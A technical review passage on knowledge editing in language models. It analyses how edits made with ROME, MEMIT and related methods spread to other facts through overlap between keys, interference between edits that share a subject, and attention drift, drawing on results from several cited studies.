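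Researchers could separate the effect of endings from that of meaning by comparing three groups of subject pairs in an edited layer. The first would contain related subjects whose names end alike, such as the Russian writers Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. The second would contain related subjects whose names end differently, such as the Russian poets Mayakovsky and Pasternak. The third would contain unrelated subjects whose names end in the same token. If endings still dominate, the first and third groups should have the largest overlaps, and if meaning dominates, the first two should.

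## Does overlap between keys predict which facts are damaged?

Overlap between keys predicts how strongly an edit disturbs another fact better than it predicts whether the answer changes. In ordinary language models, the similarity of two subjects' hidden states predicts the size of the disturbance well. But in small models trained on artificial facts, some facts seem to receive most of an edit's residual without their answers changing.

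### Ranking facts before an edit

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tests a score called CLaRE, which estimates in advance how much an edit to one fact will disturb another. The score is the cosine between the two facts' hidden states at the last token of each subject, taken from the last layer that editing methods usually change (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct).

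To check the score, they took 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how the model's response to the other changed. The first measure, the logit shift, is the length of the difference between the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The second is the change, up or down, in the log-probability of the old answer. They repeated the test with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods designed to limit side effects, RECT and PRUNE.

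The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each range covers the five editors. GradSim is an older score based on gradients.

| Model | Measure of disturbance | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Logit shift | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability of old answer | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
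| GPT-J | Logit shift | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability of old answer | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logit shift | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Log-probability of old answer | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

These correlations are high for a score that uses only the unedited model. The score ignores the relation, the old answer and the new one, except where the words before the subject affect its hidden state. The correlations support the linear account's central claim that the similarity between two subjects' representations largely determines how much of an edit to one carries over to the other.

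### Why gradient similarity does worse

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GradSim to study when a model correctly updates facts that follow from an edit. For a pair of facts, GradSim takes the gradient of each answer's probability with respect to the model's weights and computes the cosine between the two gradients. It correlated strongly with successful updating, with a correlation as high as 0.85. But on the two RippleEdits criteria for facts that should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's log-probability, so it is a weak baseline for predicting unwanted changes.

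Linear algebra suggests a reason. Consider only the edited matrix W and the subject's last token. The gradient for a fact x is then gₓkₓᵀ, where kₓ is the key and gₓ is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to make the answer more likely. The cosine between two such gradients is a product:

cos(gₓ, g_y) · cos(kₓ, k_y)

The first factor is the similarity of the directions that favour the two answers, and the second is the similarity of the keys. The logit shift counts a change in any direction, so for that measure the first factor mostly adds noise. Real gradients cover every weight and token, so the true relationship is less tidy.

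For facts about the same subject, the keys are almost the same and only the first factor varies. In an example from Qin and colleagues, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and the edited model then tends to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. In edits of this kind, GradSim was much higher for the inserted object than for the answer that should follow, here "Arabic". The gradient can therefore help explain which wrong answer appears, which comparing keys cannot do.

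### How far to trust the correlations

Baser and colleagues ran a trial with AlphaEdit and chose 1,000 pairs that covered a broad range of logit shifts, rather than drawing pairs at random. In a random sample, most shifts would probably be small and their order would depend more on noise, so the correlation would likely be lower.

The sampling, as described, may also include pairs about the same subject. Such pairs have nearly identical hidden states and receive nearly all of the residual, so choosing pairs with large shifts would tend to include them. If the sample contains many, part of the correlation reflects only the known difference between facts about the edited subject and facts about other subjects. Reporting the correlation separately for pairs with different subjects would show whether this is the case.

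The figures for Llama-3 are uncertain as well. A second analysis, described in the paper as using the same pairs, gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 with the logit shift instead of 0.80 to 0.88. In GPT-J, the correlation for MEMIT is 0.91 in one table and 0.80 in the other.

CLaRE also measures a different overlap from the one in the editing formula. The key is a nonlinear function of the hidden state entering the MLP, while CLaRE uses the hidden state leaving the layer, without whitening. The two overlaps can have very different values. Most of CLaRE's cosines across 11,427 facts lie between 0.2 and 0.6, but Liu, Si and colleagues measured the keys themselves and found average cosines near zero between different subjects, including in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

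This difference may explain a threshold in the CLaRE results. When the cosine between two facts' hidden states was below about 0.7, editing one fact hardly changed the other, but above 0.7 the changes grew quickly. Baser and colleagues suggest that facts within about 45 degrees of each other share a subspace. A simpler possibility is that all the hidden states have a component in common. If each state is the sum of a shared vector and an individual vector of the same length at right angles to it, the cosine between two states is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine between their individual vectors. Unrelated subjects would then score 0.5, and a score of 0.7 would correspond to a c of only 0.4. A gradual increase in real overlap could look like a threshold because scores up to 0.5 would reflect only the shared vector.

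Computing the whitened overlap p for the same pairs would test the linear account more directly, at least for ROME.

### A disturbance is not a changed answer

Neither measure shows whether the model's answer changed. Baser and colleagues list some pairs with high scores and, in their view, minimal effects. In GPT-2 XL, editing the capital of Denmark changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" as the capital of Sweden by only 0.07, although the pair's CLaRE score was 0.88. But for another pair on the list, the official languages of the Italian Republic and the Dutch Republic, the change was 2.12. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of "Dutch" rose or fell by a factor of about eight. Whether such a change would alter the answer depends on how much more probable "Dutch" was than other answers before the edit.

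High scores are also too common for each one to mean a lost fact. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship scores above 0.7 with 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection. Facts about Audrey Hepburn and Mark Wahlberg score that high with similar numbers of facts. If an edit to Winslet's citizenship changed even half of those answers, ordinary specificity tests would show far more damage from single edits than they do. Baser and colleagues call the score an indicator of risk. It may be most reliable for identifying facts that an edit is unlikely to damage, since they found very few large effects among pairs with low scores.

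### Edits in models with artificial facts

In a model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which facts the model has learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small models on invented facts. The facts involved 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names. Every name was a single token, so every fact was a three-token sequence of subject, relation and object. They trained models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on a fifth of the possible wordings, and the trained models answered about 99% of all the wordings correctly.

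They arranged the facts in two kinds of graph. In the uniform graph, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. In the power-law graph, a few entities had many links and most had few, which is closer to the real world. They then used ROME to replace the object of one fact at a time with a new entity. They edited the first layer, which causal tracing had identified as the most important.

The table compares facts about the edited subject with facts that have the edited relation but a different subject. "Kept" is the share of facts for which the model still gave its old answer. "Update" is the average size of the change the edit makes to the layer's output.

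| Graph | Layers | Same subject, kept | Same relation, kept | Same subject, update | Same relation, update | Ratio of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 12 | 39.6% | 99.75% | 8.4 | 5.3 | 0.63 |
| Uniform | 24 | 35.9% | 99.05% | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.77 |
| Power-law | 6 | 47.6% | 99.86% | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Power-law | 12 | 24.8% | 99.93% | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.66 |
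| Power-law | 24 | 16.5% | 99.80% | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.80 |

The edits damaged many facts about the edited subject and almost none about other subjects, as in ordinary language models. Facts about the edited subject also received larger updates, which Takahashi and colleagues present as an explanation for the difference in damage. This explanation looks good in the 6-layer model with the uniform graph, where the updates were five times as large for facts about the edited subject as for facts about other subjects.

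Overlap between keys does not explain which facts are damaged in the 24-layer model with the power-law graph. Facts about other subjects received 80% as large an update as facts about the edited subject, yet 99.8% of them survived, compared with 16.5% of facts about the edited subject.

### How can a fact survive most of the update?

The ratio in the last column should be close to the average whitened overlap p between the edited subject and the others, because the subject comes first in every prompt, so facts about the edited subject receive the whole residual. This assumes that the researchers read the keys at the subject's token, which they do not specify. The ratios are far above the average overlap of about zero that Hu and colleagues found in ordinary models. One possible reason is that all these subjects are first tokens, whose keys may share a large component.

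Under the margin condition, a fact can survive a large share of the residual if its old answer was far enough ahead, but margins alone are unlikely to explain the results here. If the inserted object got the same push for every subject, that push would have to exceed the margins of nearly all the edited facts, since 95% of the edits in this model made the new object the top answer. Yet 80% of the push would have to be smaller than the margins of nearly all the facts about other subjects. Both can be true only if almost every margin falls in the narrow range between 80% and 100% of the push.

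More likely, the same vector has different effects on different subjects. Part of the residual cancels what the layer previously contributed about the edited subject. Another subject's output doesn't contain that contribution, so subtracting it may do little harm. The part that adds the new object may also work only in combination with the rest of the edited subject's representation.

If this is right, facts about the edited subject should often be lost without the new object taking their place. Results for the 12-layer model with the uniform graph fit this prediction. On facts about the edited subject, the old answer was still more likely than the new object in 89.8% of cases, but it remained the top answer in only 39.6%, so in about half of the cases the model must have switched to some third entity. The edit seems to have damaged the model's information about the subject more than it spread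 the new object.

In some models, facts about other subjects may have survived partly because the edit generalised poorly to other wordings. In the 24-layer model with the uniform graph, the new object became the top answer for only 17% of prompts that used another name for the same relation, so the edit was closely tied to one prompt. But facts about other subjects also survived in the 24-layer model with the power-law graph, where the figure was 76%.

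These models differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter for overlap. Their subjects are single tokens, so the experiment cannot show how a shared last name or ending affects the spread. The edits also went into the first layer, before attention can bring in context. Even so, the results show that predicting damage requires knowing how the residual affects the particular subject, as well as the size of the update.

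### Which facts about the edited subject are lost?

Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the power-law graph, edits to well-connected subjects caused much larger drops in the model's overall accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 in the three models. A subject with more links has more facts that share its key, and nearly all the damage falls on those facts, so the total loss would rise with their number even if each fact were no more fragile. In the uniform graph, where subjects differ less in their number of links, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33.

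Larger changes to the subject's hidden state also tended to do more damage. The size of the change is the length of the residual, because the hidden state immediately after the edited layer changes by exactly the residual. The rank correlation between this length and damage was about 0.3 in the uniform graph and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller power-law models, but close to zero (−0.05) in the largest one. A longer residual should produce a larger push, but well-connected subjects may also need larger edits, which would produce some of the same correlation.

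The other comparisons are between changed and unchanged facts about the same subject. These facts all receive the same residual, so any difference between them must come from later layers or from their margins.

- Lost facts had relations more similar to the edited one. The average cosine was 0.59 for lost facts and 0.49 for surviving ones in the 6-layer uniform model, and the difference had the same direction in all six models. Later layers probably extract similar information for similar relations, so the new object gets a stronger push.
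- Lost facts had answers in slightly more crowded parts of the model's output space in five of the six models. The difference was very small except in the 24-layer power-law model (0.48 against 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1), and it was reversed in the 6-layer uniform model. Close competitors should make a margin smaller, but this is weak evidence for it.
- Lost facts had more "distorted" representations, meaning that a given change to the subject produced a larger change in the final output. This could not have predicted the damage, because the researchers calculated it from the change that the edit itself caused.

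Results from ordinary models only partly support the finding about relations, because the same pattern appeared on the FINE-KED benchmark for some editors and models but not others.

### Does overlap predict forgetting in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning does not use ROME's formula, so it offers a separate test of whether overlap matters. Kaplan and colleagues, whose memory model links forgetting to the overlap between new and old keys, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on the countries of invented places. Some names recombined real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The language model learned both kinds completely. The researchers then checked how often it still correctly answered questions about real facts that it had reliably gotten right before fine-tuning.

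With a million new facts, the recombined names lowered accuracy on the old facts by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The number of new facts therefore can't be the main cause. Changing the answers from real countries to invented ones or random labels also made little difference. The loss was still 38 to 41 points for recombined names and about 4 for identifiers.

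They also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each recombined name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine between the last-token hidden states of each kind of name and those of real city names. The table gives the cosines in the last layer and the loss of accuracy after training on 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Cosine with real cities before training | Loss on old facts |
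|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order was the same in every layer after the earliest ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing facts, because the researchers changed the names while keeping the relation, the answers and the training procedure the same. But there are only four averages, and the names also differ in how much they look like places. The experiment doesn't show whether, within one group, the model forgot the cities closest to the new names. The cosines are again unwhitened. A cosine of 0.45 went with very little forgetting, which fits the idea that even unrelated hidden states share a component.

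In an experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues compared well-known facts with facts that the model answered correctly only under some prompts. Fine-tuning on new facts lowered performance by about 13 points on the well-known facts and 21 points on the others. The difference was similar in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the drops were 11 to 12 points and 18 to 19 points. Facts that the model knew less firmly were easier to lose, as we would expect if their margins were smaller.

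### Names and popular answers

A larger study of fine-tuning seems at first to contradict the overlap account. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of about 433,000 facts from Wikipedia and fine-tuned four recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families on false replacements for some of them. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and tested facts up to five links away from each update. They compared the updated entity's name with the name of the entity in each of about 139,000 tested facts.

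| Similarity of names (0 to 1) | Share of pairs | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

The overall correlation between name similarity and lost answers was only 0.05, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that similar names do not explain most of the errors. But the similarity measure counts how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. Names that are far apart by that count can still produce similar keys, as "Michael Jordan" and "Kobe" seem to in Llama-2-7B. The jump in the last row also resembles the few very large values among Hu and colleagues' overlaps. Some of that jump may instead come from facts about the updated subject itself, which the top group could contain because it includes identical names.

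It is harder to explain by overlap why the models lost about 35% of answers even when the names had almost nothing in common. This loss is far larger than the one a single ROME edit causes for other subjects, which suggests that the training broadly affected all the tested facts. The models kept their accuracy on a separate set of 50 unrelated questions, so they had not lost their general ability to answer questions.

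The popularity of the answer was a better predictor. The researchers measured it by counting how many facts in the network have the same object. In all four models, facts with popular answers were more likely to become wrong. This finding differs from Takahashi and colleagues' result on well-connected subjects because it concerns the object and is a rate of loss per fact, so having more facts to lose cannot explain it. One possible reason is that subjects with popular answers, such as the many people born in London, have similar keys and receive more of each other's updates. Another is that popular answers have many close competitors. Measuring the keys and margins of the lost facts would help distinguish these explanations.

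### Can the order of the training data change the spread?

If the arrangement of keys affects how edits spread, the same edits might do different damage to models that learned the same facts in different ways. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained two 110-million-parameter models on the same invented biographies, which followed 25,000 people from 2000 to 2024 and recorded details such as their university, employer and city. They shuffled all the records for one model. For the other, they shuffled only the records from before 2021 and presented each person's later records in chronological order.

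They then made the same 60 edits to both models with four editors, including ENCORE, a method related to MEMIT and designed for long series of edits. The table gives the share of answers that changed about other people and about the edited person's earlier history.

| Editor | Other people, all shuffled | Other people, recent records in order | Own history, all shuffled | Own history, recent records in order |
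|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.2% | 2.1% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| MEMIT | 2.2% | 0.9% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 3.2% | 1.2% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| ENCORE | 2.1% | 0.8% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

Putting the recent records in order cut the damage to other people's facts by 50% to 63%, although both models had seen the same records. How far an edit spreads to other subjects therefore depends partly on how the model learned the facts, not only on the facts themselves and the editor.

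Zhao and Zhu did not measure the overlap between keys, so better-separated keys are only one possible explanation. They found that the model with ordered records needed fewer training steps to learn a new fact by LoRA, mainly because its initial gradients were larger. An editor may likewise need a smaller residual to change an answer in that model, which would reduce the damage everywhere. Consistent with this, damage to the edited person's history also fell for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ENCORE.

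ROME's results are harder to explain that way. Its damage to other people's facts halved, but its damage to the edited person's own history stayed at around 80%. If the residual had become much weaker, more of that history should have survived. Less overlap between different people's keys would produce this pattern, because facts about the edited person would still receive nearly the whole residual. The questions about a person's history put the year before the name, as in "In 2010, John Ivy Bi worked at", so their keys may have differed somewhat from the edited one, but evidently not enough to protect the old answers. Larger margins for other people's facts could also produce the pattern, and 60 edits are a small sample. Comparing the whitened overlaps in the two models would show whether the order of the data had moved the keys apart.

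## What happens when two edits share a subject?

Suppose one edit changes John Smith's sport and another changes his country. Both edits have the same key, which depends only on the name and the words before it, but they have different values. A matrix returns only one output for a given input, so it can't return both values. The linear account therefore predicts that edits about one person will interfere with each other far more than edits about different people, and experiments show that they do. These experiments test the effect of shared keys more directly than correlations across existing facts do, because researchers can change whether the edits share a key while keeping the relations and objects the same.

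### Equal keys in a batch

MEMIT writes a batch of edits by least squares. Suppose that n edits have the same key k and the values v₁ to vₙ. Whatever matrix MEMIT chooses, its output for k is a single vector x, and the squared error on these edits is

Σ‖x − vᵢ‖² = n‖x − v̄‖² + Σ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

where v̄ is the average of the values. The last sum does not depend on x, so no choice of matrix can reduce it. The rest is zero when x = v̄, so the best the layer can do is return the average value.

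MEMIT also tries to keep the layer's old outputs, which pulls the result back slightly. Putting equal keys into its formula gives

Ŵk = Wk + nq/(1 + nq) · δ̄, with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

where δ̄ is the average of the residuals. With two edits, each fact gets less than half of its own residual. It gets an equal share of the other edit's residual, which may push the model towards the wrong object.

An exact method such as ROME cannot write the two edits together, because Ŵk = v₁ and Ŵk = v₂ contradict each other. Liu, Si and colleagues give the exact solution for several edits as R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. If two keys are equal, KᵀC⁻¹K has two identical rows, so it has no inverse.

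When the relation comes before the name, the keys are only nearly equal. If two edits' keys have the same length after whitening and a cosine of c, MEMIT writes a fraction q(1 + c)/(1 + q(1 + c)) of the average residual, but only q(1 − c)/(1 + q(1 − c)) of each residual's difference from that average. If q is 10, the second fraction is 91% at c = 0, 50% at c = 0.9 and 9% at c = 0.99. The interference should therefore fade gradually as the keys become less similar.

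### Equal keys in sequence

Suppose ROME changes John Smith's sport and then, in a separate edit, his country. After the sport edit, the layer returns v₁ for his name. The country edit makes the layer return v₂ instead by adding the residual v₂ − v₁, which cancels v₁ completely. The model keeps the new sport only if v₂ happens to encode it too.

The second edit might preserve the new sport, because the search for v₂ takes place in a model that already has the first edit. But the objective only rewards the new country and penalizes changes to what sort of thing John Smith is, so the new sport is no better protected than any other fact about him.

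Protecting earlier edits does not resolve the conflict. If least squares gives the old value a weight of w and the new one a weight of 1, the layer returns (w·v₁ + v₂)/(w + 1), so protecting one fact more strongly weakens the edit to the other. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit works less well when new edits conflict with existing knowledge. AlphaEdit+ adjusts the weights on earlier edits and relaxes the restriction on which directions an edit may use.

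### One subject or a hundred

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, built two sets of edits that differ only in their subjects. They took 100 facts about people from Wikidata, one for each of 100 relations. In one set, all the facts use the name John Smith, and in the other, each fact uses a different name. For example, the first set contains "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama", and the second contains "Paul Morand's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama".

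Batch size had almost no effect on MEMIT's success when the subjects differed. When all the edits were about John Smith, success dropped sharply with only two edits and fell below 50% with ten. The table gives the results for 100 edits, including MEMIT-Merge, a modified editor explained below. Specificity is the share of facts about other subjects that stayed the same.

| Model | Editor | Success, 100 subjects | Success, one subject | Specificity, 100 subjects | Specificity, one subject |
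|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT-Merge | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
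| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT-Merge | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

MEMIT's scores of 0.27 to 0.38 for edits to one subject may be little better than no edit. Liu, Si and colleagues found that unedited models already scored 22% to 26% on a different set of same-subject edits. Each residual also contributes only 1% to an average of 100 residuals.

The specificity scores also fit the linear account. When all 100 edits share a subject, they go to a single key, so another person's key receives a share of one vector, whereas edits to 100 different people can each add something to it. This explains MEMIT's near-perfect specificity on one subject better than its low success does. Dong and colleagues favor the latter explanation, since failed edits hardly change the model, but MEMIT-Merge had nearly the same specificity with about twice as many successful edits.

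Fine-tuning one layer serves as a control. In GPT-J it succeeded on 52% of the edits about John Smith and 47% of those about different people, and in Llama-3 on 67% and 73%. A hundred facts about one person are therefore not much harder for a model to learn than a hundred facts about different people. Fine-tuning can also change the layer's output at later tokens, where the keys depend on the relation, so it does not have to fit all the facts into one value. However, it was far less selective, with specificity below 0.3 in both models.

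### Moving the keys apart

Dong and colleagues also varied the distance between keys. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", nothing comes before the name, so all 100 prompts produce the same key and the average distance is zero. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes first and can influence the key. This wording raised the average distance to 10.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For 100 different people, the distance was about 26 with either wording.

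They then compared groups of edits whose keys were about 0, 10 and 25 apart, and MEMIT succeeded more often when the keys were further apart. (The paper calls this a negative correlation, apparently by mistake.) The two closer groups contain the same facts about the same person, so sharing a subject cannot by itself explain the difference between them. But the two groups word those facts differently, and one wording might be easier to edit. Comparing MEMIT's success with both wordings on the 100 different people would test this.

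MEMIT stored more of the facts in the middle group than it did with identical keys, although the middle group's keys differed only slightly. Their distance of 10.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.84 if all the keys have the same length and those of different people are roughly at right angles.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, looked at the mixture of residuals directly. They write the change in the layer's output for edit i as a weighted sum of all the residuals in the batch, with weights

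βᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀM⁻¹kᵢ, where M = Σ kkᵀ over the edits

Adding another edit with key kⱼ lowers the weight of edit i's own residual by (kᵢᵀM⁻¹kⱼ)² / (1 + kⱼᵀM⁻¹kⱼ), with M taken before the addition. This reduction is never negative and is largest when the keys are similar. Including C₀, which the formula omits, would not change the direction of the effect. For two example subjects, Dai and colleagues found that each edit's own weight fell steadily as they added facts about the same subject, while the weights on those other facts grew. The weights on edits to other subjects stayed negligible.

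An edit's own residual still had the largest weight in these examples. If the keys had been identical, all the subject's residuals would have had equal weight, so the keys must have differed slightly.

In a batch of 10,000 zsRE edits, the success of MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit declined as the number of facts per subject rose. The success of Dai and colleagues' own editor declined much less. It searches for residuals that are similar whenever the keys are similar, so averaging the residuals loses less of each one.

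### One value for several facts

MEMIT-Merge removes the contradiction before writing anything. It groups the edits by subject and searches for one value that produces all of a subject's new answers:

L(v) = −Σ log P_v[oⱼ | s, rⱼ], summing over the subject's edits j

Each subject then has one key and one value. In batches where MEMIT's success rate fell to about 50%, MEMIT-Merge's stayed above 90%. This supports the diagnosis, because the two methods edit the same layers, use the same keys, and differ only in how they compute the values.

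Even so, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on only 51% to 71% of the edits when John Smith had 100 new facts. The matrix no longer has to return different outputs for one key, so the remaining failures probably come from the search for a value. Liu, Si and colleagues compared the directions in which different facts about a subject push the value. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average cosines between these gradients were only 0.04 to 0.08. The directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, and a step that helps one fact does almost nothing for the others, rather than working against them as the researchers' description of a conflict implies. If 100 facts each need a push of the same length in perpendicular directions, the combined vector must be ten times as long as the vector for one fact. The search has only 35 steps and a penalty on long vectors, so it may stop before the vector is long enough for every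 fact.

The joint values were also more fragile. When Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to the values, the model kept giving the right answers only up to a noise length of about 23, compared with 93 for single edits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the limit was 1.7 for joint values and 10.2 for single edits. The researchers suggest that single edits tolerate so much noise because the model tends to give the new object whenever the subject comes up. That tendency doesn't help with a joint value, which has to produce a different answer for each relation.

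A single value works well when there are only a few facts per subject. MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 99.2% of such edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the prompt had the same form as the edit prompt. When Liu, Si and colleagues asked for the same facts through instructions and questions, success fell to 75.5%, which is consistent with smaller margins.

### Later edits weaken earlier ones

CounterFact averages 1.1 records per subject, so even a large batch of its edits rarely contains several about the same subject. To fill this gap, *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced S²RKE, a benchmark of 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, with 3 to 13 edits per subject.

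They tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, comparing edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. They repeated each test 30 times with different edits. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse on edits that shared a subject when the researchers made the edits one after another. MEMIT and PMET also did much worse on these edits when the researchers made them in batches, which ROME does not support. Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that changes individual neurons showed little difference, but their edits generally worked less well, so their performance had less room to fall.

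A smaller test with MEMIT on GPT-J kept the total number of edits fixed and gave each subject one, two or three. Success fell as the number per subject rose, but the neighbourhood score hardly changed. The interference mostly affected the shared subject, as we would expect if its key overlaps little with other subjects' keys.

Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits harm earlier ones by making a series of edits and scoring only the first. The last edit had the same subject as the first in one condition and a different subject in the other. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject, an effect they call "related knowledge perturbation". A long series of edits can also damage a model in general, but that damage should be similar in both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

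They also used MEMIT to make pairs of edits in GPT-J and measured the cosine between the two keys. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects differed. This result alone doesn't show whether the drop came from the similar keys or from another consequence of sharing a subject. Dong and colleagues' change of wording is better evidence about the cause.

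*SetKE* (2025) found a similar result with a different method of locating facts. It used gradients to trace facts with shared elements to individual neurons in GPT-2, and the facts relied on many of the same neurons. These neurons are the entries of the key.

### Lost edits and damaged knowledge

These experiments show that the key at the end of a name identifies the subject much more than the relation, and that the edited matrix treats nearly equal keys as nearly the same input. They provide less evidence about partial overlap between different subjects. Editing facts about 100 people with the surname Smith would test whether a shared ending makes keys similar. If it does, MEMIT should do worse on them than on 100 people with unrelated names.

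Failing to store two edits is also a different problem from damaging facts that the model learned in training. A model can answer many questions about one person even though they all share a key, because training adjusts the whole network so that one value can serve all the relations. MEMIT instead computes a separate value for each new fact, which creates a conflict when two facts share a key.

A batch of edits that fails may do less damage to the subject's other facts than a single edit that succeeds. Averaging weakens every edit in a batch. If the residuals are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the average of 100 is only a tenth as long as one of them, so a failed batch might leave John Smith's old facts largely intact. A single ROME edit writes its full residual and succeeds, but the R-Specificity test shows that the edited model often favors the new object on unrelated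 questions. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested the subject's unedited facts, so their results do not show how much of that knowledge survived.

When edits are made in sequence, the damage to the earlier edit is more like the damage an edit does to older knowledge, because the later edit replaces an output that carries both. But a ROME edit changes only one layer, while a fact from training may also be stored elsewhere in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single sparse mask over the weights restored the original answer for more than 80% of the edits used to train the mask and 70% of new ones, so the edits had not erased the old facts. An inserted fact may not be stored anywhere else once another edit overwrites its value. Researchers could measure the difference by making two ROME edits to one subject and comparing how often the second destroys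 the first with how often it destroys facts from training, using similar margins in both groups.

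## Is the damage done by shared keys or by attention to the edited subject?

After ROME edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model tends to place the Pyramids there too if the prompt mentions the tower. This doesn't require the two subjects to have similar keys. Wang and colleagues argue that after an edit, the attention layers in the middle and upper parts of the model give too much weight to the edited subject and copy the new object into answers where it doesn't belong. They call this change in attention weights "attention drift."

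Attention drift and the linear account mostly describe successive steps, so they conflict less than they appear to. The edited matrix adds a share of the residual at every token whose key overlaps with the edited key, and attention then carries the new information to the end of the prompt. The amount of damage depends largely on attention when the prompt names the edited subject, but in other prompts the damage can only start from an overlap between keys.

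### Copying edited activations into the original model

An attention layer contains several heads. Each head gives the current token and every earlier token its own weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight.

Wang and colleagues used two tasks to study GPT-J after ROME edits to layer 5. The relation task uses a question about the edited subject that is unrelated to the edit, such as what colour the Eiffel Tower is. The distraction task puts the edited statement before a question about another subject, as CounterFact+ does.

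To find where the error enters, they ran the edited model on these prompts and saved every layer's output. They then ran the original model on the same prompts, replacing its outputs at one token in six consecutive layers with the saved ones. On the distraction task, the whole edit lowered the probability of the true answer by 5.26 percentage points. Substituting the edited model's MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and substituting its attention outputs from the middle and upper layers at the last token of the prompt lowered it by up to 3.74 points.

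The two reductions add up to much more than the total, so they probably reflect the same damage. The MLP outputs likely carry the new information when it enters the model, and the attention outputs likely carry it when it reaches the last token.

This experiment doesn't show whether the heads changed their weights. Let α be the weight that a head gives to the subject's last token before the edit, and α* its weight afterwards. Let h be the hidden state at that token, and g(h) the amount by which reading h raises the score of the new object. If g is linear and the layers in between pass the residual δ on unchanged, the edit changes the head's contribution by

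α*·g(h + pδ) − α·g(h) = α·p·g(δ) + (α* − α)·g(h + pδ)

where p is the whitened overlap with the edited key. The first term is new content that the head reads at its old weight. The second is attention drift. If p is zero at every token of the prompt, the edit changes none of the hidden states and both terms vanish.

### Does more drift go with more wrong answers?

Wang and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence between an attention head's weights before and after the edit, summed over heads and layers. Drift correlated with the probability of the inserted object at 0.49 on the distraction task and 0.62 on the relation task.

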